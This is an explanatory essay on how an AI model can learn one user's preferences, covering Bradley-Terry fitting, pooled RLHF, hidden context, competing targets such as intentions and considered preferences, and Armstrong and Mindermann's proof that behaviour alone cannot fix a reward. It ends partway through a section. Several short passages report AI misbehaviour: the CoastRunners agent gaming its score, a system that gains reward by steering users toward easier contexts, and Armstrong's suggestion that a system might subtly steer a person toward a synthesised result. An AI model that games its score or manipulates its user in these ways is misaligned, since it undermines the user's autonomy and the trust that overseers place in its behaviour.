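# How an AI System Can Learn One Person's Preferences

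## What it means to learn one person's preferences

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they choose, rate, correct or say. Search engines, advertising systems and film recommenders have long used it, and chatbots now do too. Chatbot developers usually pool many people's answers and train one system for everybody. To learn one person's preferences, however, a system has to predict which options that person would rank higher, including options nobody has judged yet, and it cannot assume that she wants what most people want.

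Ana is an invented user whose assistant answers her questions, plans her meals and books her travel. She likes longer answers that spell out their reservations, while many people would rather have two sentences. She eats fish but no meat. When she flies, she pays extra to avoid changing planes, up to a limit she could not state if asked. Her food rule fits in one sentence and rarely has exceptions. Answer length comes up dozens of times a day, and a mistake wastes a few seconds of her time. She flies only a few times a year, so the assistant has little past behaviour to learn from, and a mistake can waste a day or a few hundred euros.

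### Preferences, utilities and choices

A preference is a user's ranking of one option over another in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, meaning they belong to somebody, and comparative, meaning they always involve a second option. "Ana would rather have the fish than the omelette tonight" states a preference in this sense, but "Ana likes fish" does not, because it doesn't compare fish with anything else.

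A utility function gives each option a number, so that preferred options score higher. The ranking comes first and the numbers only describe it, so a flight with utility 2 is not twice as pleasant as a flight with utility 1. (Researchers speak of a reward function when the numbers score steps in a sequence of actions. The word has stuck in language-model training, where a "reward model" scores whole answers.)

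A utility function can represent Ana's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means she also prefers A to C. Suppose she prefers flight 1 to flight 2 because it is cheaper, flight 2 to flight 3 because it leaves later, and flight 3 to flight 1 because it is direct. No three numbers assigned to the flights can match these preferences. Real people do have circular preferences like these, so a utility function always simplifies their preferences somewhat.

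Ana also slips. On a tired evening she may book the worse flight. A choice model therefore gives the probability that a person with a given utility function picks each option. Most choice models assume noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality): people choose better options more often, with random errors. The usual formula for two options is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

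P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the direct flight has utility 2 for Ana and the flight with a change has utility 1, the gap is 1. The probability that she books the direct flight is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 0.73, so she books it roughly 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0 the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Estimation uses the same formula to infer the gap from her choices. If Ana picks one option over another nine times out of ten, the gap that fits best is ln(9), or about 2.2.

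The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility doesn't change its predictions. A difference measures how reliably Ana chooses one option over another, not how much she cares. If she takes the aisle seat over the window seat 99 times in 100, the formula gives a difference of 4.6, though she might not pay five euros to get the aisle seat.

### Training on pooled comparisons

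*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that became standard for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and used them to fit a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single score. They fitted it so that its scores, put into the Bradley-Terry formula, made the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

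The reward model has no input for who did the ranking, so it is a pooled model, one that fits many people's answers as if they came from one person. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of pooling the de facto standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that pooling assumes annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth.

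That assumption is plausible within a narrow group. The OpenAI contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the people they were trained on. But these contractors had been screened and worked from the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

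Developers now combine preference comparisons with other material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, but describes the later training as aiming for the values in a written constitution. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics (lists of grading criteria) and preference comparisons as the two main kinds of feedback where no automatic check exists. A constitution or a common rubric can be more explicit than a set of comparisons, but it is still one standard for all users, including Ana.

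### What happens to the other 40%

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes an imagined pool of raters in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A model trained on this pool's preferences would give caveats far less than 40% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry fit turns the 60/40 split into a small reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Reinforcement learning can then widen the split considerably. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that with two possible answers, the best policy under the standard objective gives each one a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting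 model. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, each share is raised to the tenth power, and 0.6^10 is about 58 times 0.4^10. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer now gives the direct one 98% of the time. Ana, who is in the 40%, gets the kind of answer she prefers about once in sixty questions.

Whether this is a fault depends on where the 40% comes from. Slocum and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If so, strongly favouring the majority filters out errors, much as a majority vote would.

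*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how much it helps to know who the user is. It compares a player who must pick an answer before learning who the user is with a player who picks afterwards. Suppose 60% of people always want directness and 40% always want caveats. The first player can satisfy 60% of users by picking directness, while the second can satisfy all of them. If instead each person picks directness six times out of ten, the pooled data look the same, but knowing the user doesn't help and both players score 60%.

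So the percentages alone cannot show whether there is anything personal to learn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise preferences alone do not identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A simple remedy is to store an anonymous rater number with each comparison, as Barreto and colleagues do, so that one person's answers stay together.

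The problem also grows with the number of topics. If opinion splits 60/40 on formality, on detail and on tone, and the three splits are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a pairwise choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives examples of conditional preferences, such as behaviour that people want only on request.

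### Hidden context

The general result behind these cases is a few years old. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. The identity of the rater is the obvious example. They proved that when Bradley-Terry fitting meets hidden context, it ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from an eighteenth-century voting rule: the average probability that an option beats the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a model free to give any option any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Zermelo.)

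In a made-up example, raters compare four answers: a direct one, one with full caveats, a compromise with a single caveat, and a rambling one that hedges everything. The 60% rank them direct, compromise, full caveats, rambling. The 40% rank them full caveats, compromise, rambling, direct. The direct answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The compromise beats the direct answer 40% of the time, the full caveats 60% and the rambling answer always, so its Borda count is 67%. The pooled model therefore ranks the compromise first, although no rater did. Removing the rambling answer makes the direct one win, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

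Borda counts also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2, yet answers that include it lose four comparisons out of five, and training removes it. More data would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility in every case. The ranking is correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They also warn that a system that follows whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

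Collecting all the data from Ana removes the largest piece of hidden context, but not all of it. Her answers may still depend on the day of the week or on who is coming to dinner, and the assistant may know neither.

### How much do people share?

Any method for learning from people has to assume something about what they have in common. The pooled model makes the strongest assumption, which is that everyone wants the same thing and differences between their answers are errors.

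A weaker assumption is that people want different things but the same features matter to all of them. Barreto and colleagues write a person's utility as a weighted sum of shared features, with weights specific to that person. Suppose the features of a flight are its price and number of changes, and Ana's weights are −1 for each hundred euros and −1.5 for each change. A direct flight that costs a hundred euros more than a flight with one change then has a utility 0.5 higher for her, and by the Bradley-Terry formula she would book it 62% of the time. Her brother, with weights of −2 and −0.5, would book it 18% of the time. Because the same two features describe both of them, the assistant has only two weights to learn for each person.

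The weakest position is that people's preferences have nothing in common. Ana may turn down a hotel or a dish for a reason that appears in nobody else's data, and then other people's answers don't help. A system that takes this position can't err by assuming too much, but it has to get all its evidence from Ana.

A system for one person has to drop the single objective for everyone. Most methods that learn from a few answers also assume that everyone's preferences depend on the same features, and that assumption needs examining. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), an early robotics study, gives it some support. The researchers learned an extra feature separately for each user. The features differed, but most users converged on some notion of speed, heading and collision avoidance. But there is not much else to care about in how a robot moves, and preferences about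 food or conversation can vary more.

### The case for personal preferences, and against

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training for an "average user" who may not exist. A few thousand annotators supply the comparisons, but billions of people are affected by the result. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF, but uses it to make the looser point that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgement. She also cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, and argues that people are entitled to define their own preferences rather than have a majority's norms imposed on them.

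Her boldest claim is that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making things worse for anyone else. The analysis by Barreto and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. Where users agree, a model that tells them apart may need more examples than a pooled model to reach the same accuracy, so the pooled model is often the better choice.

Gârbacea lists six objections to her own position. The three less serious ones are that pooled models are already good enough, that preferences are too unstable to learn from, and that raw capability should come first.

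One is scale, since billions of users would mean billions of models or preference histories, and most users will give very little data. She answers that small add-on modules make this practical (one existing system serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor) and that a few examples per person can be enough. She acknowledges that new users remain a problem because the system has no data on them.

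Another concern is shared standards. If the assistant behaves differently for everyone, it is hard to say what an auditor should audit or what a user is entitled to expect. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone and level of detail vary while accuracy and safety rules stay the same. But style and accuracy can be hard to separate, as her own example shows. A caveat is a matter of style in an answer about wine, but in an answer about the dose of a medicine it may be part of the truth, and a user who prefers directness would be worse off without it.

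The last risk is manipulation. A system that has learned which arguments move Ana could use them over months to nudge her wishes towards whatever suits the system's owner. Gârbacea takes this risk seriously, but replies that pooled models influence people too, by making them more alike. She cites a finding that after prolonged use of language models, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions. That is evidence of a drawback of pooled models, but it does not measure how much harm a persuader with a detailed picture of one person could do. Her claim that such risks are manageable rests on safeguards such as letting users inspect and delete what the system has learned about them.

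## Deciding what to infer: choices, wishes, considered judgments or interests

A system that serves only Ana still has to decide what to infer about her preferences. On Sunday she asks her assistant for a week of healthy home-cooked dinners, but over the past two months she has ordered takeaway on five nights out of seven, usually fried noodles with prawns. Her request and her past orders suggest different dinners.

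In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The system would serve Ana different food depending on which of these it followed.

### What she says, means and does

A system that follows Ana's instructions to the letter returns seven recipes, including one for chicken, because she didn't mention meat this time, and one for Thursday, even though the same assistant has booked her on an evening flight that day. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. But unlike cleverer targets, literal obedience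 lets Ana predict what she will get and see which words to change when the plan is wrong.

To follow Ana's intention, the assistant has to work out what she meant, so it drops the chicken and the Thursday dinner and picks dishes that suit a small kitchen. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this gap between words and meaning, though closing it may take a complete model of how people use language. But intentions can be mistaken. Ana intends to cook six nights this week, but she has managed only two a week since spring, so the spinach will have gone off by Friday. She also has no intention about many of the things an assistant must decide, such as what to buy when the shop runs out of cod.

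If the assistant goes by her revealed preferences, it skips the recipes and orders noodles at eight. There is more to be said for this than it sounds. The system already has the data, behaviour can guide it when nobody is giving instructions, and people often describe themselves as better eaters than they are. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings brought users substantial gains over a plain bestseller list, although some users gained much more than others. (The measure was consumer surplus, which economists normally work out from choices, so the experiment cannot show that choices are the right yardstick.)

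An order can reflect many things. Ana orders when she is tired and the fridge is empty, from whatever the app lists first. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of someone who "hate-watches" a video and never wants to see another like it, while the recommender counts the view as interest. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers need evidence besides choices, including introspection and discussion. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, and that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little learn to want little. Ana might order quite differently if she had a decent kitchen and finished work earlier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

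Asking for a meal plan on Sunday was also something Ana did, so anyone who trusts her behaviour over her words has to explain why Tuesday's order counts as behaviour and her request doesn't.

### What she would want on reflection

A considered preference, which Gabriel calls an informed preference, is what Ana would prefer if she had the relevant facts and had thought it over. Suppose she learned that the noodles cost her 100 euros a week and that she sleeps badly after eating them. She might settle on a plan that appears in neither her request nor her order history: three quick dinners at home, grilled fish from a restaurant on two nights, and noodles on Friday because she likes them.

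The most direct evidence on this target comes from a study of news recommendations, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and received one recommendation, chosen to match their actual preferences, to match their ideal preferences, or at random.

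The two kinds of model picked different articles for 2,504 participants in the personalised groups. Of these, 52% accepted the "actual" pick and 40% the "ideal" one, and people enjoyed the actual pick more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But those who read the ideal pick felt more strongly that it had left them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

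Participants gave these ratings minutes after reading a single article. Of the people shown an ideal pick, 60% chose a random draw from ten articles over the recommendation. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, which a real app can't require. The "ideal" ratings also aren't quite considered preferences, because participants got no new facts or time to reflect, and some may have reported what they thought a good reader would want. Still, the experiment shows that a system can learn the two targets separately from one person's reactions, and that users notice a difference depending on which one it serves.

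Gabriel worries that nobody can observe what a person would want on reflection. The system has to correct the preferences it does observe, and the correction depends on somebody's idea of clear thinking. Reflection also doesn't guarantee a good result because, as Hume held, someone who is fully informed and reasons well can still have any goal, including a harmful one. The practical danger is that an assistant overconfident about what Ana would want has a reason to ignore what she says she wants. But Ana is usually there, so the assistant can give her the facts and let her consider them herself.

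### What is good for her, and what she thinks is right

Gabriel defines interests as what is objectively best for a person, including goods such as health, nutrition, autonomy and social relationships. A system that served Ana's interests would give her lentils, less salt and a standing Wednesday dinner with a friend. People disagree less about these basic goods than about which goals are rational, and a system that promoted these goods would not help her harm herself. Gabriel's main objection is that something can be in a person's interest without the person having a right to it, as with theft, but this hardly matters when choosing dinner. Two other problems matter more for a personal assistant. A list of human goods is too coarse to help it choose between cod and an omelette. Autonomy is also on the list, so imposing a diet on Ana damages one of the interests the diet is meant to serve.

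The remaining target is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If Ana cares about overfishing or couriers' pay, the system accounts for this when planning her week, even if she forgets to mention it. Gabriel favours this approach because moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct a system as they like unless it would harm someone else. It is difficult to settle which principles to use and who chooses them.

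*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to build on. It proposes counting a criterion as a value only if a person uses it to make choices and it isn't just a means to something else. Ana might value dinner as the hour when she stops working. A takeaway eaten slowly at the table would satisfy that, but a fifty-minute recipe might not.

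### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted to combine a person's conflicting wishes instead of choosing among them. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. He and Sören Mindermann had already proved that observing behaviour is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. So he looked for preferences in the small mental models people use to imagine how things might go.

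Armstrong uses the term "partial preference" for a comparison between two versions of one situation that ignores the rest of the universe. Someone who thinks about going to the cinema and would rather take a friend than go alone is comparing two versions of one evening. Ana has many partial preferences. For example, she prefers hot food in twenty minutes to an hour at the stove, vegetables to fried noodles, and spending eight euros to spending twenty. Armstrong counts these as her preferences by definition. Observation could not settle what counts as a preference, so this is a normative assumption, and he makes it openly.

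To collect Ana's preferences, a system would ask her short hypothetical questions, because a long set-up could sway her answers. It would weight each preference by how strongly she holds it, and give less weight to her answers about extreme situations. Then it would group similar preferences, extend them to cases she hasn't thought about, put them on a common scale and add them up. It would also correct for false beliefs. If she wants to go on a juice diet only because she thinks it will help her sleep, and it won't, the system would keep her preference for better sleep and drop her preference for the diet.

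Suppose speed has a weight of 3 for Ana, vegetables 2 and saving money 0.5. Takeaway scores 3 and cooking scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so takeaway wins.

Ana also has preferences about her preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. She wishes convenience mattered less to her. The system uses such wishes to adjust the weights. If this wish is strong enough to halve the weight on speed, takeaway's score falls to 1.5 and cooking ranks first. A weaker wish that cut the weight by only a tenth would leave takeaway ahead, at 2.7.

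Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be as more fragile than preferences about the world, and combines these identity preferences so that none disappears. Roughly, the system judges an option by its least satisfied preference instead of the total. Suppose Ana wants to be someone who cooks and also someone who can drop everything and go out. A strict plan scores 10 and 0 on these wishes, and a loose plan scores 4 and 4. The strict plan has the higher total, 10 to 8, but the system would choose the loose plan because its lowest score is 4 rather than 0.

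Her views on the procedure can also change it, for example if she thinks simple principles should count for more. Where she has no such views, default rules apply, so the process always produces an answer.

Armstrong wants that answer to be a utility function, for stability. He argues that an agent without one loses value through inconsistent choices and that its preferences can drift. He would rather keep Ana's preferences messy than have her reflect until they all agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium, because the easiest way to reach that state is to have very few preferences. He finds gaps hardest to handle, since people have no preferences about situations they have never considered, but few such situations arise with Ana's dinners.

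### Is there anything to get right?

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, objects that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, until bigger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features did better. The objection is stronger now that language models have learned a great deal about how people express wants without any module for partial preferences.

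The writer also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, because a system that can tell which mental model lay behind Ana's answer must already be very good at interpreting people. Relying on meta-preferences also looks risky, because people often endorse rules about reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine applied them. Ana might well say "always hold me to my plan" and regret it on the night her father goes into hospital.

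A commenter on that post proposed a simpler method, in which the system finds every reasonable interpretation of what the person has said so far, constructs cases where the interpretations disagree, and asks the person about those cases. The writer replied that people give unreliable answers about unfamiliar situations. That is a serious problem if the system will shape the far future, but much less serious if it only books flights.

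A commenter on the agenda raised the most fundamental objection, that preferences exist only within some model of a person. Once designers have decided how to model Ana and how to learn from her, the commenter argued, there is no separate "actual preference" to check the result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

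Under his answer, the system can no longer be wrong about Ana by missing a fact about her true utility function, but it can still predict her choices badly or give an account of her that she reads and rejects. Armstrong expected such rejections, because people dislike hearing from a machine what they truly prefer. He suggested involving the person in constructing the function, and also floated having the system subtly steer the person towards the result, if its designers were confident that the result was safe. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the system less, and asked why they shouldn't simply change the function themselves. For an assistant with one user the commenter is surely right, because if nothing else can settle what Ana prefers, her freedom to correct the estimate is the most important check on it.

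### Reasons, and values without a common scale

Armstrong still assumes that one utility function can represent what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a ranking leaves out the reason behind it, and that without the reason a system cannot tell how the preference extends to something new.

For example, if Ana avoids meat for the sake of animals, she may be glad to try beef grown from cells in a factory. If meat disgusts her, she will refuse the beef, and perhaps a very realistic soya burger too. Every dinner she has eaten so far fits both explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as "healthy" or "kind", weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides.

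Sometimes a person cannot weigh two options against each other. For example, they might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, adding a hundred euros a month to one option would decide the choice, but here it may not. Such preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them. A system that relies on a utility function will favour an option anyway, before the person has formed a view.

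Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than satisfy preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what the user wants. It informs her about hard choices and leaves them to her, puts her values ahead of a passing request when they conflict, and refuses to help her harm others. They point out that the raters who compare chatbot answers already apply such standards, since developers ask them which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like for themselves.

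### The test of a personal assistant

The preference view is strongest for an assistant like Ana's. She is its only user, she bears most of the consequences, and she trades price against comfort every time she flies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people readily weigh their values against each other in tasks such as buying groceries and planning travel, so a single score can represent the result. An assistant told only to "be a good assistant" can't choose between two flights without knowing how much weight Ana gives to price and changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences.

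A defender of preferences can also argue that Ana's reasons can enter the model as features of the options, and that her wish to make hard choices herself is one more preference, about how the assistant behaves. Somebody also has to write the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society. A user with unusual tastes may see this as no different from the pooled model.

But the preference view gives the assistant no good way to handle Sunday's request, because Ana's preferences conflict and she may have no further preference about which one the assistant should serve. The view also creates a bad incentive when a single score covers everything the assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that a system which maximises its total score across contexts gains by steering the user into contexts where high scores are easier to get. An assistant scored on how well Ana keeps to her meal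 plans could raise its score by talking her into easier plans. Better estimates of her taste in food would not prevent this, but a rule against manipulating the user is meant to.

In practice, developers combine the two approaches. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith list five things to weigh: the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing. They apply a test of considered preference to dependence on the assistant, treating it as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

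OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stays closer to the user's intentions. It says the assistant should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, but never act on goals that the user has not stated and the instructions do not imply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone. When a user has said little, the *Model Spec* has the assistant assume the preferences of an average, reasonable person. The pooled model is therefore a starting point that the user's own words and history can override.

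So the role standard governs how the assistant treats Ana, and her preferences determine nearly all the details. Its developers need to estimate those preferences, record any reasons she gives, and allow for cases where she has no preference yet.

### Choosing a target

The system can then choose which of Ana's preferences to serve based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether she can answer a question in time. Limits on harm to other people apply in every case.

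| Situation | Target | What Ana's assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo | Her intention, with past choices filling in the details | Puts the noodle restaurant first when she asks for takeaway |
| Cheap once, costly when repeated | Her considered preference, which she states and can revise | Shows her the past two months and asks how often she wants to cook |
| Costly or hard to undo, and she can answer | Her decision, after she has seen the main facts | Shows the price and refund terms before buying a ticket |
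| Costly or hard to undo, and she cannot answer | An option that is acceptable under most targets, with her basic interests as a minimum | Holds a refundable seat if the airline cancels her connection while she is in the air |

One disappointing dinner order wastes twenty euros, but five orders a week cost more than 5,000 euros a year and make up most of what Ana eats. The assistant should therefore ask her how to resolve the conflict. If she asks for three nights of cooking and no comments about the other four, the assistant should aim for that. Her past orders can then help it decide which three nights and which dishes, but they don't show that she didn't mean what she said. Her request also doesn't entitle the assistant to hide the delivery app.

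An assistant can also ask too many questions. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm every trivial step get used to confirming everything. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions in one message, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and starts booking only after the user agrees. When a user's goals remain unclear, the assistant should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. For example, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

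## Why choices alone do not reveal what a person wants

Every evening at about nine, Ana goes into her kitchen, passes a bowl of fruit and opens a packet of crisps. Her assistant does the weekly shopping. To do better than just buying more crisps, it needs to estimate the preferences behind her behaviour. Copying her past choices would repeat any mistakes she makes, and would give no guidance when she spends a month abroad and the shops sell different things.

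Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse version in 2000, but economists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers at Google used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Driving is a favourable case, though, because drivers mostly do want to reach their destinations.

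### Ambiguities that do little harm

As with utilities, adding the same amount to every reward changes no prediction. If Ana always takes the best option, neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, so rewards of 2 for crisps and 1 for fruit predict the same behaviour as 200 and 100. The assistant doesn't have to choose between these, because they all rank her options alike. (Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how often she slips fixes the scale.)

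Limited observation also leaves gaps. If the assistant has only seen Ana choose between crisps and fruit, it can't tell where she would rank olives. If she chose perfectly, it could fill such gaps by watching her in enough different situations. But people choose badly in systematic ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this creates an ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove.

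### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Its output is a policy, π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they then assume that the observer already knows Ana's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, and exactly how the world responds to her actions. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

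Three extreme pairs of planner and reward show what this means for the crisps.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants crisps and never makes a mistake | More crisps |
| Reversed: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants anything but crisps and always gets it wrong | The opposite of whatever she does |
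| Indifferent: takes the crisps whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

All three pairs correctly predict that Ana will choose crisps every evening. So does a more sensible account, in which she enjoys crisps but would on the whole rather eat fruit, and gives in when she is tired. The greedy pair is less sensible than it may look, because it applies to her whole life. If she misses a flight or burns the fish, it implies that she wanted to.

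Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart by watching how she plays when she can see Bob's cards, but only by already assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

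The error can be costly. Regret is the gap between what the best policy would have earned under the person's true reward function and what the assistant's policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: for whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the assistant follows, under some reward function it does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward function. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits Ana's behaviour. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant buys Ana one of two snacks. At worst, it buys a snack worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a regret of 2. If it always buys crisps, its regret could be 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no rule can lower it further.

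The bound covers every reward function the assistant cannot rule out, and some of these may be very unlikely. But to judge that a reward function is unlikely given the person's behaviour, the assistant needs assumptions about which planners are likely, and it cannot get those from the behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the possibility that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

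A program can produce Ana's policy from any pair that fits her by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more symbols to build each pair in the table. For the greedy pair, it adds the rule "reward 1 if the action matches the policy" and a search for the action with the highest reward. The extreme pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits Ana can be.

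The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how biased Ana is in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Anyone describing Ana's biases therefore has to make decisions that her policy does not settle.

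We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish the sensible account of Ana, in which she mostly pursues what she wants, from one in which she wants the opposite and mostly defeats herself. The second account puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The signs cancel, so both accounts predict the same behavior, and their programs are nearly the same length.

Part of this argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which need few symbols for operations such as adding a minus sign. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing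 open problem.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer. They can't measure its length exactly because they have no formal definition of "sensible", and having one would probably already solve the problem. The conjecture could fail because a complicated account can still be the shortest one available. If Ana's behaviour comes from wants and biases, the shortest program for her policy may contain them, and the pairs in the table would then have to be built on top of it. Even then, the mirror image would be only a few symbols longer or shorter, depending on the language, and such a small difference is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to be healthy or ill.

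### Assuming that mistakes are random

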